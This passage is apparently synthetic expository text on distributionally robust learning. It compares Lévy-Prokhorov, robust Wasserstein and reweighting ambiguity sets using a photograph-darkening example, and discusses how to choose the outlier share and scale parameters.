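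| Lévy-Prokhorov ball, ε = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 |
| Robust W1 ball, ρ = 0.01 | 0 | at most 0.1 | infinite |
| Reweighting (Kullback-Leibler) plus transport | about 10 | at most 0.1 | 0.02 |

The Lévy-Prokhorov ball handles all three, but this flexibility can weaken the bound. Suppose an engineer knows only that the average movement is at most 0.1 stops. Then at most a fraction 0.1/t of the mass can move farther than t, so the W1 ball lies inside the Lévy-Prokhorov ball with ε = t and ρ = 0.1/t, for every t. For the ten photographs, the best choice of t is just under 0.3, which certifies an accuracy of 70 − 33.3 = 36.7%, while the W1 ball certifies 50%. The Lévy-Prokhorov bound is weaker because its ball includes shifts that the engineer has already ruled out, such as moving a third of the photographs arbitrarily far.

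Every extra parameter also needs its own justification. In the reweighting example, I chose θ₁ = 17 so that the two kinds of change would count equally.

The value of θ₁ depends on the unit. In tenths of a stop, the squared distances are 100 times larger, so θ₁ would have to be 0.17. The data don't determine how many stops of darkening are as bad as doubling the share of ties. Nietert and colleagues show that upper limits on the unknown parameters are enough for a loose guarantee. Matching the best possible rate requires knowing the Wasserstein radius and either the share of outliers or the limit on spread, each to within a constant factor.

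The share ρ is no easier to estimate from two samples than the Wasserstein radius. In high dimensions, sampling error alone brings the estimate close to 1. It would be better to base ρ on maintenance records that show how often a camera produces a black frame, or on an audit of how many labels are wrong.
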